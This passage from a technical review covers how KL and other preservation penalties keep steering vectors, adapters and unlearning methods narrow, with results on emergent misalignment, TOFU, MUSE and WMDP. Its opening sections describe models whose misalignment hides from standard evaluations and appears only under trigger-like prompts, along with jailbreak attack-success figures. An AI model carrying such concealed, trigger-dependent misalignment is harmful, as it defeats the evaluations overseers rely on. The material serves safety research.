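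Some models trained with lighter penalties also scored 0% on the general questions, but emergent misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. With heavier penalties, scaling up the parameters didn't bring misalignment back. This matters for any vector whose strength is chosen after training, because the penalty is computed only at the strength used during training. Testing the vector at several times that strength is an easy way to check for this problem.

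A misaligned model can also score 0% on a fixed set of questions because its misalignment appears only when the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was 22.3% even for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, the harmful data were poisonous fish recipes, and the misaligned answers appeared when a question mentioned the sea or fishing.

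Dubiński and colleagues tested mixing, later training on good data and changes to the training prompts, but not a KL penalty. A penalised vector could still have the same weakness. If the later layers react to medical words, a nurse's question about politics might elicit answers that the general questions never do. The retain examples from finance and similar domains might not prevent that.

### The broad solution fits better

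Soligo and colleagues then asked why training prefers the general solution when a narrow one also exists. They rescaled each trained intervention to a range of norms and measured its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, as direction B did in the example above. Even at their best norm, they had a higher loss than the general solutions.

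The robustness test mixed each solution *x* with orthogonal noise *y*, using √(1−ε²)*x* + ε*y*. For any ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. Scale may explain part of this difference, because if *y* has the same norm as *x*, a longer vector receives more noise.

In a third test, they trained a narrow solution, then removed the KL penalty and kept training. The steering vector and the adapters all went back to general misalignment. Conversely, adding the penalty to a model that was already broadly misaligned eventually made its misalignment narrow.

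Some of this follows from the mathematics of the penalty. Training with a penalty can't reach a lower target loss than the best solution without one, so a higher loss for the narrow solution is no surprise. The return has a similar explanation. Where the penalised loss is at a minimum,

$$-\nabla L_{\text{target}} = \lambda\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}$$

Once the penalty is removed, the next step of gradient descent follows the left-hand side, which is also the direction in which divergence on the retain set rises fastest, so some drift is guaranteed. In the experiment, the drift led back to general misalignment, which was not guaranteed, since it could have ended in some other mild change to non-medical answers.

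The penalty has to stay in place throughout training. A developer who makes a narrow vector and later fine-tunes it on more medical examples without the retain set should expect it to broaden.

### Why would "be bad at everything" be easier to learn?

Turner, a co-author of the study, has suggested that a narrow solution relies on an imperfect mechanism for detecting medical questions. The model needs this mechanism to give bad advice only on those questions. A model that gives bad advice on every topic doesn't need it, and training on purely medical data doesn't penalise the broader behaviour.

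Cross-entropy heavily penalizes the gate's mistakes. Suppose the broadly misaligned model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, and the gated model gives it 0.95 when its gate opens, for a loss of 0.05. If the gate stays shut on one medical question in twenty, and the harmful token then has a probability of 0.001, the loss on each of those questions is 6.9. The gated model's average loss is then 0.39, more than three times the broad model's, even though its loss was lower on 95% of the questions.

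The gate can raise the loss even though language models are very good at recognising medical questions and would seldom get one completely wrong. Jaw pain, for example, may be a medical or a dental matter, and a model that is 95% sure it is medical will hedge. If the model blends its misaligned and aligned behaviours in that proportion, and gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9 when misaligned, the token's overall probability is about 0.855. The loss is then 0.16, compared with 0.11 for a model that doesn't have to decide. The gap is small, but it recurs throughout training. This version of the explanation predicts that a narrow model is less confident in its bad advice when a question looks less medical. That would be simple to measure, but until someone does, the gate remains a plausible explanation devised to fit the losses already observed.

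The gate explains why adding a condition requires something extra, but not why behaviours as different as bad medical advice and a wish for world domination should go together. Soligo and colleagues suggest that the link comes from pre-training. They found that models trained on different harmful datasets converged on the same linear direction for general misalignment, and that this direction influenced text like that used in pre-training more than the narrow direction did. If a model already has a compact representation of a bad character, strengthening it is a simple way to produce bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for other tasks in which narrow training has broad effects. In their account, fine-tuning finds a vector for a concept that the model already uses elsewhere.

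Different adapters may be able to serve different functions, which a single vector can't do. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier study by the same group, some rank-1 adapters responded mainly to the narrow subject of the training data while others carried the general misalignment. The penalty also succeeded with a single constant vector, even though the model's later layers must then do all the work of distinguishing the narrow subject from other inputs.

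The training data could also favour a broad rule. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a general disposition to be misaligned might reproduce the answers more easily than a rule limited to medical questions. Harmful advice from many human authors would be a useful comparison.

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) dispute that there is one general direction. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts that told a model to act evil showed no such trend, which counts against the idea that training simply switches on an evil persona.

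The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. In the Olmo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, at −0.04. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore hold among datasets that share a style. If so, a narrow vector is hard to train because the model represents the retain prompts and the target prompts similarly, and the difficulty should depend on how similar they are. The two views are at least partly compatible, since all advice-like prompts can share a direction that is absent from code.

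### Could something simpler than a penalty do it?

Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to be enough to keep the effect of training narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They looked for a run that had learned the training data equally well but was less misaligned elsewhere, and the differences they found shrank as they evaluated more answers. Across most of their models and datasets, lower training loss went with more misalignment, so training doesn't miss the narrow solution merely by chance.

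Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found the same pattern across five models. They plotted the rate of unsafe answers in the training domain against the rate in another domain, after converting both with the inverse normal cumulative distribution function. The runs for each pair of domains fell close to one straight line. Lowering the rank of an adapter or adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, mostly moved a model down the line, meaning that the unsafe behavior spread less because the model had learned less of it. The slope changed by at most 0.13.

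That explanation can't account for the narrow models of Soligo and colleagues, which gave as much bad medical advice as the unpenalised model but no misaligned general answers. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, but they found that the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice changed with the layers they trained. It was 0.37 when they trained only the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained only the first three.

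That finding doesn't consistently hold for steering vectors. Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct at different depths, with vectors computed from average activations, and found no consistent relation between depth and spread. Steering middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and steering early or late layers often produced few. Soligo and colleagues saw a hint of the depth effect with single-layer adapters. Adapters in layers 29 to 31 sometimes learned a narrow solution without a penalty, but in those cases the model gave little bad medical advice.

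Another idea is to find the direction that carries general misalignment and keep the training away from it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that this backfired in one case. While training all the weights of a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice, they steered it away from such a direction. Misaligned answers to general questions rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along matched random directions didn't raise them, and the result held in three training runs.

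With insecure code, however, making the training updates orthogonal to the direction reduced the spread. Drake and Eberstadt regard the broad persona as a shortcut that lowers the loss when a method has too little capacity to learn the task directly. In their account, this happened when low-rank adapters were trained on insecure code. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were trained on the same data. With openly harmful medical advice, the persona was part of a wider solution, and blocking one direction didn't block the rest.

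A KL penalty can be applied without knowing which direction makes a steering vector's effects general, because it penalises any change in the model's outputs on the retain set. Results from Soligo and colleagues suggest this is useful. Three main components accounted for 79% of the variance in their steering vectors' paths through training, and a heavier penalty mostly suppressed the first. But those three weren't enough to reproduce the misaligned behaviour, so the researchers couldn't label one component "narrow" and another "general". Fine-tuning defences against emergent misalignment apply the same idea of penalising output changes to larger sets of weights.

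### Training the model to tolerate the vector

In KL-then-steer, the older method, Stickland and colleagues train a model to tolerate steering. Because the gradient updates the model's weights, training can change how the later layers respond to the vector.

At each step, Stickland and colleagues pick an unwelcome concept, such as crime or anger, and build a steering vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences that contrast it with a harmless one, such as tennis. They multiply the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and add it to the model's activations while it processes ordinary questions. They train a rank-128 adapter to bring the steered outputs back to those of the original model. Some batches have no vector, which helps the model keep its normal abilities without steering.

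As written, this objective would make the model ignore steering altogether. Steering still worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, because the training covered ordinary questions and left jailbreaks out. The retain set therefore determines where steering works in this method too, but through the prompts it omits.

Stickland and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat with a vector meant to make it more cautious. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. They measured safety with an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

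| Steering strength | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, KL-then-steer | Attack success, original | Attack success, KL-then-steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 92% | 90% |
| −0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 86% | 88% |
| −0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 74% | 74% |

At the strongest setting, both models resisted the attack equally well, and the trained one scored half a point higher on MT-Bench. But steering still lowered the trained model's score by 1.46 points, compared with 1.86 for the original model. The adapter also helped with a vector it hadn't been trained for. When the researchers steered the models against agreeing with a user's wrong answers, the trained model agreed less often than the original at the same strength and gave more correct answers.

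They also tried adding the vector only when a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged a request unsafe. With this classifier, the original model performed about as well as the KL-then-steer model did without it. The classifier judged every MT-Bench request safe, so none of them were steered. This method needs memory for a second model roughly as large as the first, but it makes a constant vector conditional without the steered model having to learn the condition.

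## How do unlearning methods protect what should be kept?

A ROME edit specifies the answer the model should give, whereas unlearning often starts with only the text the model should stop producing. If a developer wants a model to forget an invented author's birthplace, the forget set contains the question and the true answer, but no replacement. The true answer would become less likely whether the model learned to name another city, admit ignorance or repeat commas.

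If the forget text continues with the first token in the earlier toy distribution, where the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a step of gradient ascent changes the logits in proportion to (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not those tokens make sense. The steps grow as the old answer's probability falls, whereas in an edit they shrink as the new answer's probability approaches 1. The forget loss therefore never reaches a minimum, so something else has to limit how much the model changes.

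ROME also has a formula that limits the disturbance to other keys, and it changes only one matrix. Unlearning usually changes many weights over many steps, often with the retain loss as the only protection. When Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent alone to remove a tenth of the TOFU authors in *GUARD*, the average probability of correct answers about the remaining authors fell to 0.06%.

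### Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO

For a question *x* with answer *y* in the forget set *F*, gradient ascent minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set *R*:

$$L_{\text{diff}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log p_\phi(y \mid x)\big]$$

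*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that λ is typically 1 and that the forget term still tends to dominate the updates. This is unsurprising when the model has already learned the retain texts well, because the retain term's gradient is then small until unlearning damages performance on those texts.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the forget loss itself. It adapts a method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but keeps only the rejected ones:

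$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\phi) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\phi(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,p_\phi^{\beta}}{p_\phi^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

The weight *w* is 1 at the start and shrinks as the model forgets. When an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, *w* is 0.02 for β = 1 but still 0.77 for β = 0.1, so NPO with a small β behaves much like gradient ascent.

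Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows forgetting once it has gone far enough, but it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured its side effects with the dot product of two gradients, one from the unlearning loss and one from the ordinary loss on data outside the forget set. A negative product means the unlearning step makes the model worse on that other data. The product was closer to zero for NPO than for gradient ascent but still negative, so NPO also needs a retain term.

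### What each retain loss permits

Three retain losses are common. Two are the cross-entropy and KL losses described earlier. The third is the squared distance between activations, which for a retain answer of *T* tokens is

$$L_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big\|h^{\ell}_\phi(t) - h^{\ell}_0(t)\big\|^2$$

where *h*^ℓ(*t*) is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*.

Cross-entropy keeps training the model on the retain texts, so it can correct earlier mistakes. It can also make the model memorise the retain answers, which would raise its score on those questions without protecting anything else.

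A KL penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes. In unlearning, the reference model has also learned the forget set. If that material influenced its answers to retain questions, the penalty preserves the influence, even though a model that had never seen the material would answer differently. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) uses original-to-modified KL because it penalises the modified model's low probabilities on tokens the original model was confident about, while *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) uses modified-to-original KL.

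The squared distance between activations comes from Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. RMU picks a random direction **u** and a scale *c*, and pushes the activations on forget texts towards *c***u**, a fixed but meaningless target. On retain texts, RMU keeps the activations at the same layer close to those of the reference model.

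Matching activations is stricter than matching outputs in one respect, because it also penalises internal changes that don't affect the next-token distribution. But it penalises changes of equal size equally, whatever their effect on the output. Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Moving the activation by 0.1 along one direction changes the difference between their logits by 1, while the same move along another direction leaves the logits unchanged. The squared distance is 0.01 in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.12 nats in the first and zero in the second. The activation loss also doesn't penalise changes in the layers above ℓ. This doesn't matter in RMU, because training changes only layer ℓ and the layers just below it.

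Retain losses also differ in how much memory and storage they need. Every retain loss requires a forward and a backward pass through the model being trained. The KL and activation losses also need either a frozen reference model or its stored outputs. The frozen model takes about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. The table shows the space the stored outputs take, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and activations with 4,096 entries, as in Llama-2-7B, at two bytes per number.

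| Retain loss | Extra forward pass | Storage per token instead of that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | None |
| KL | Whole reference model | 64 kilobytes |
| Activation distance | Reference model up to layer ℓ | 8 kilobytes |

RMU often uses an early layer. If it uses layer 7 of a 32-layer model, neither the reference model nor the model being trained has to run the layers above it. NPO also needs the reference model, but only for one probability per forget answer, which a developer can compute before training.

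### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Most of the evidence comes from three 2024 benchmarks. TOFU has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and researchers try to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors (the forget set). Because the authors are invented, researchers can also train a model that never saw the forget set and compare the unlearned model with it.

MUSE, from Shi and colleagues, tests unlearning of copyrighted text on a collection of BBC news articles and a collection of books. It measures how closely a model reproduces forget passages, how well it answers questions about them, and how well it answers questions about the retain texts. It also tests for signs that the forget texts were in the training data. Even perfect unlearning can leave a forget score above zero. On the books, a model trained without the forget texts scored 30.3 on questions about them, compared with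 47.1 for the original model.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, together with RMU. Unlearning should lower accuracy on these questions to near chance (25%) without changing accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Changing only the retain loss

*A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) says that earlier experiments often favoured KL over cross-entropy. Newer comparisons that keep the forget loss fixed give less support for preferring KL in general.

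*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* has the largest set of comparisons, pairing several forget losses with either cross-entropy or original-to-modified KL. The table gives its results for Llama-2-7B-chat after removing 10% of the TOFU authors. Higher is better for both the utility and forgetting scores. The utility score combines six measures on retained authors, real authors and world facts. The forgetting score combines measures of how little the model's answers reveal with a measure of how varied their wording is.

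| Forget loss | Utility with cross-entropy | Utility with KL | Forgetting with cross-entropy | Forgetting with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.9 | 75.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 50.3 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 70.4 |
| Training on "I don't know" answers | 5.3 | 7.5 | 58.8 | 59.1 |
| Maximum entropy | 73.4 | 73.8 | 46.0 | 44.3 |
| Attention smoothing | 73.8 | 73.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

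Maximum entropy trains the model towards a uniform distribution on answers in the forget set. Attention smoothing trains the model to imitate a version of itself whose attention is spread more evenly. That version loses facts sooner than grammar.

Replacing cross-entropy with KL as the retain loss changed utility by less than 3 points for every forget loss except gradient ascent, while the choice of forget loss changed it by almost 70. With gradient ascent, KL gave higher utility than cross-entropy here, but when the researchers removed 5% of the authors, KL scored 20.1 and cross-entropy 29.3. Utility was also lower after removing fewer authors, so these runs look too unstable to show which retain loss is better.

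KL did better than cross-entropy in a test on real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already learned about. With NPO, utility on comparable people outside the forget set was 27.3 with KL and 21.4 with cross-entropy, and forgetting was about equal. With attention smoothing, utility was 55.8 with KL and 54.1 with cross-entropy. But with NPO, the average on four general tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, was slightly lower with KL (47.6) than with cross-entropy (48.8).

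*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) tested gradient ascent and NPO with each retain loss on the MUSE news articles. It scored question answering on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Knowledge of forget articles | Knowledge of retain articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy | 0.00 | 0.17 |
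| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| NPO alone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO with cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| NPO with KL | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Without a retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO both destroyed all measured knowledge. With gradient ascent, KL preserved more knowledge of the retain articles than cross-entropy did, but also far more of the forget articles. With NPO, cross-entropy preserved more of both. On TOFU, cross-entropy did better than KL with gradient ascent. A score comparing the probabilities of right and wrong answers about retained authors was 0.39 with cross-entropy and 0.11 with KL, and the model reproduced almost nothing from the forget set with either loss. Wan and colleagues trained on TOFU for 20 epochs, compared with 5 in the attention-smoothing experiments, and used twice the learning rate. These differences may explain why a different retain loss worked better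 with gradient ascent.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the three retain losses on Llama-2-7B and 5% of TOFU, with NPO as the forget loss. Using the same dot products as before, they found that KL protected most strongly, cross-entropy also helped, and the activation loss was unstable. They recommend KL as the default.

That recommendation is weaker than it sounds. They added each retain loss without its own weight, although the three losses have different scales. They also measured protection by the gradient of the ordinary loss on retained data, which is the same gradient that cross-entropy follows. For the same model and data, KL can therefore have a larger dot product with that gradient than cross-entropy does only if KL's own gradient is larger, and a higher weight on cross-entropy might make up the difference. The result also doesn't directly measure answer quality.

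The activation loss may have done poorly because it was paired with NPO. NPO acts on the model's outputs, so it can change layers that the activation loss doesn't cover, whereas RMU's forget and retain losses act on the same layer. RMU works well on WMDP with its own retain loss. In the attention-smoothing experiments, it lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.3% to 31.2% on biology and from 44.8% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A version of attention smoothing with the same activation loss for retention lowered accuracy to 32.1% on biology and 31.7% on cybersecurity, and kept MMLU at 57.5%.

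In the same comparison, LLMU lowered MMLU to 44.7% but biology accuracy only to 59.5%. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) describes LLMU as gradient ascent combined with training towards random outputs and a KL penalty on retain data. The comparison doesn't show that RMU's advantage comes from its retain loss, because the two methods also have completely different forget losses.

Another experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues shows how much the forget loss matters. They kept a KL retain term throughout and changed the forget loss. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when it takes less additional information to make the model reproduce an answer in full. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.83 on both forget and retain data. When 10% of TOFU was removed, gradient ascent reduced both scores to 0.00, while NPO reduced them about equally, to 0.14 on forget data and 0.13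 on retain data. A weighted gradient ascent, which gives less weight to tokens that have already become unlikely, reduced the forget score to 0.03 but left the retain score at 0.66.

### When the model refuses everything

Training on "I don't know" answers gives the model something to say instead, but it led to the lowest utility in the table. The likely reason, similar to the one for broad misalignment in the previous section, is that refusing every question fits the forget set perfectly and doesn't require the model to recognise which authors it should forget. The retain loss has to rule out this broad solution, and neither cross-entropy nor KL did.

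*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a retain loss for this problem, called answer preservation. For a retain question with original answer *y* and a refusal *y*′, the loss is

$$L_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\phi(y' \mid x)}{p_\phi(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss falls when the original answer becomes more likely relative to the refusal, and its gradient grows as the refusal's probability approaches the answer's. It needs no reference model, only an extra pass to compute the refusal's probability.

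With the same "I don't know" forget loss and 10% of TOFU removed, utility was 74.2 with answer preservation, 7.5 with KL and 5.3 with cross-entropy. Answer preservation also had a slightly better forgetting score, 61.3. Its utility gain is much larger than any difference between KL and cross-entropy under forget losses other than gradient ascent.

The results on real people suggest why the usual losses failed. After training on "I don't know" answers with a cross-entropy retain loss, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 78.2 to 2.6 for people it should still have known. The average probability per token of the correct answers fell only from 33.8% to 32.1%. Each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the correct answer up to that point, so the average can stay almost the same even when the model refuses from the first word.

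Suppose a model was certain of all 20 tokens in an answer, and unlearning lowers the probability of the first token to 30% without changing the others. The model will now usually start a refusal, but with either KL or cross-entropy the loss is only 1.2 nats at the first token and averages 0.06 nats over the whole answer. Answer preservation penalises this switch more directly because it compares the probability of the refusal with that of the answer.

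### Reading forgetting and utility together

A retain loss can protect what should be kept by stopping the model from unlearning what it should forget. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* reports results on the MUSE books for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the reference model in its forget loss. With KL as the retain loss, the model scored 68.1 on questions about the retain books, compared with 69.1 before unlearning, and 46.9 on questions about the forget books, compared with 47.1 before. It had largely stopped reproducing passages from the forget books word for word, but it could answer questions about them almost as well as before. With cross-entropy as the retain loss, the model scored lower on both sets of questions, with 51.6 on the retain books and 36.7 on the forget books.

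The same caution applies to the results from Wan and colleagues. Gradient ascent with KL had a better retain score than gradient ascent with cross-entropy, but relative to the original scores, the KL version kept 53% of the knowledge about forget articles and only 47% of the knowledge about retain articles. It therefore partly damaged both kinds of knowledge instead of forgetting selectively.

Low forgetting scores can be misleading too. In the test on real people, gradient ascent with KL received a forgetting score of exactly 0, even though the model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones. The score is a harmonic mean, so a zero on one measure makes the total zero, and the model's answers had no variety in their wording because it repeated itself.

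A simple average of forgetting and utility can also hide a failure on one of them. On 10% of TOFU, the original model averages 39.5 without any unlearning. A model trained to prefer refusals over the forget answers averages 37.2, with a utility of 0 and a forgetting score of 74.3. A model that has lost its ability to answer therefore scores almost as well as one that has forgotten nothing, and both look mediocre instead of useless. The harmonic mean is 6.1 for the original model and 0 for the one trained to refuse. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) uses a harmonic mean for TOFU, but for WMDP it adds the change in MMLU to the distances from chance on biology and cybersecurity, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

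A fairer comparison fixes one side and measures the other. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tuned their methods by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

$$\phi_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\phi_{\text{unlearned}} + (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{\text{original}}$$

Llama-2-7B was allowed to lose at most 5% of its performance on other data, and Phi-1.5, a smaller model, at most 10%. Methods that retain similar performance within these limits can then be compared on forgetting alone.

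*RepSelect* (2026) instead limits damage during training by stopping each run once the original-to-modified KL on 128 held-out Wikipedia passages exceeds 0.01. This KL measures damage, whatever retain loss the method uses. The researchers preferred it to cross-entropy because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning. The limit makes methods comparable only on encyclopedic text, so they may still differ in how much they damage knowledge close to the forget set.

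Even accurate scores for forgetting and utility can miss damage if no test prompt mixes forget and retain material. *BLUR* (2025) tested TOFU models on prompts that combined a retain question with a forget question. After gradient ascent with KL, overlap with the correct retain answer fell from 0.59 when the retain question was asked alone to 0.38 in the combined prompt. For NPO with KL, it fell from 0.57 to 0.36. A double question may also be harder for an intact model, so unlearning may not account for the whole drop. But users do mix topics this way, and a retain set of separate questions doesn't train the model to answer one part of a prompt while withholding the answer to the other.

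## How heavy should the penalty be?

Most of the methods described so far multiply the preservation penalty by a weight, λ. Published weights range from 0.0625, in EasyEdit's settings for ROME, to the 1,000,000 that Soligo and colleagues used for their best narrow steering vector. Developers usually find a weight by trial and error, but for small changes they can calculate its effect.

### What λ does to a small change

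Let *d* be the change in the intervention parameters from the point where the model behaves exactly like the reference model. The KL divergence and its slope are both zero at that point, so for a small change the leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^T F d$$

The Fisher matrix *F* describes how strongly the next-token probabilities on the retain set respond to each parameter. If a parameter's diagonal entry in *F* is 4, changing that parameter alone by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02 nats. *F* is the same for both directions of the KL divergence, so the choice of direction hardly matters while the change is small.

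The target loss does have a slope at the starting point. If *g* is minus its gradient, a small change lowers the target loss by about *g*ᵀ*d*, and training minimises

$$-g^T d + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,d^T F d$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ*Fd* = *g*, and therefore

$$d = \frac{F^{-1}g}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{target gain} = \frac{g^T F^{-1} g}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{retain KL} = \frac{g^T F^{-1} g}{2\lambda^2}$$

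Doubling the penalty weight λ halves the target gain and divides the retain-set KL by four. Because the KL scales with the square of the gain, reducing the gain by a tenth reduces the KL by almost a fifth.

Suppose an intervention has two parameters, with *g* = (1, 1), so both are equally useful for the target. On the retain set, *F* is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.04. On some other prompts, which the penalty doesn't cover, both diagonal entries are 4. The table compares two penalised changes with an unpenalised one that follows *g* until it reaches the same gain as the first penalised change.

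| Training | Change *d* | Target gain | Retain KL | KL on the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | (0.025, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0.13 | 12.5 |
| λ = 20 | (0.0125, 1.25) | 1.3 | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| No penalty, same gain as λ = 10 | (1.26, 1.26) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

With λ at 10, nearly all of the change goes into the second parameter, because changing it has little effect on the retain KL. For the same gain, the penalty cuts the retain KL to a twenty-fifth of its unpenalized value but doubles the divergence on the other prompts.

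A heavier penalty doesn't correct this. Raising λ to 20 halves both parameters and leaves their ratio at 1 to 100. The damage on the other prompts falls only because the whole intervention is weaker. If the developer then doubles its strength to restore the effect, the damage returns too. To change the direction, the developer has to change *F*, which means choosing different retain prompts or different parameters to train.

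*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) raises the same concern about unlearning. A sampled retain set covers only part of a model's knowledge, so updates may damage knowledge along directions that the sample constrains poorly. The method confines updates to directions in which the retain representations vary little (those with small eigenvalues). Lowering the eigenvalue cut-off from 0.01 to 0.001, which protects the sampled directions more strictly, weakened forgetting but left the measured utility nearly unchanged.

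### Where the approximation fails

The formula for *d* assumes that training runs until the penalty alone balances the target loss. In practice, weight decay or early stopping also limits the change. Weight decay with coefficient μ turns the solution into

$$d = (\lambda F + \mu I)^{-1} g$$

and λ now affects the direction too. With μ = 1 in the two-parameter example, the second parameter changes as much as the first when λ is 0, 5 times as much when λ is 1, 29 times when λ is 10 and 98 times when λ is 1,000. A heavier penalty therefore redirects the change at first and later only shrinks it. Something similar may explain why the lighter penalties of Soligo and colleagues left a weak version of the general misalignment direction, while the heavier ones led to a narrow solution.

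*FIRM* (2026) uses the quadratic approximation to correct an unlearning update when several clients hold separate retain data. It keeps only the diagonal of each client's Fisher matrix and shrinks the coordinates of the update until the estimated damage is within a limit. This controls the estimate, not the retain loss. The limit applies to each weight tensor separately, so with 200 tensors the total estimated damage for one client could reach 200 times the limit.

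The quadratic estimate can be far too high for large changes. For example, a model might be choosing between two equally likely tokens when the intervention shifts the log-odds, the difference between their logits.

| Shift in log-odds | Quadratic estimate | Original-to-modified KL | Modified-to-original KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 0.69 |

We should therefore treat the 12.5 nats in the two-parameter example as a sign that the divergence is very large, not as a forecast of its value. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence also changes its value by a factor of six for the large shift, but barely changes it for the small one.

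The KL penalty stops getting steeper as the change to the model grows. In the two-token case, the slope of the original-to-modified KL never exceeds ½ nat per unit of log-odds. If the target loss keeps a slope of 1, as it can under gradient ascent once the old answer is unlikely, a penalty weight below 2 never stops the change from growing. The quadratic approximation wrongly implies that any positive weight eventually would. The modified-to-original KL flattens out, so it can stop restraining a change that is already large.

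Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found a similar limit in real models. In their simplified model, which predicts its training data perfectly, steering with a small strength α raises the cross-entropy in proportion to α². Because the model's predictions are perfect, this increase equals the original-to-modified KL, so the result matches the quadratic approximation. They also measured the cross-entropy of steered language models on a million tokens of web text. It rose in a U shape around zero and levelled off at large strengths. The plateau comes from normalisation inside the model, which makes the output depend on the vector alone, and not on the prompt, when the vector is very large.

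The target loss also flattens as the edit takes effect. Once the new answer is 99% likely, the remaining loss is only 0.01 nats and the slope is close to zero. Around that point, even fairly large changes in λ have little effect on the edit's success.

### Why published weights aren't comparable

Published penalty weights vary partly because programs scale the KL differently. If one program sums the KL over the 200 tokens of a retain text and another takes the mean, the first needs a weight 200 times smaller to give the same penalty. Dividing by the vocabulary size changes the scale far more, and may explain the weight of 1,000,000.

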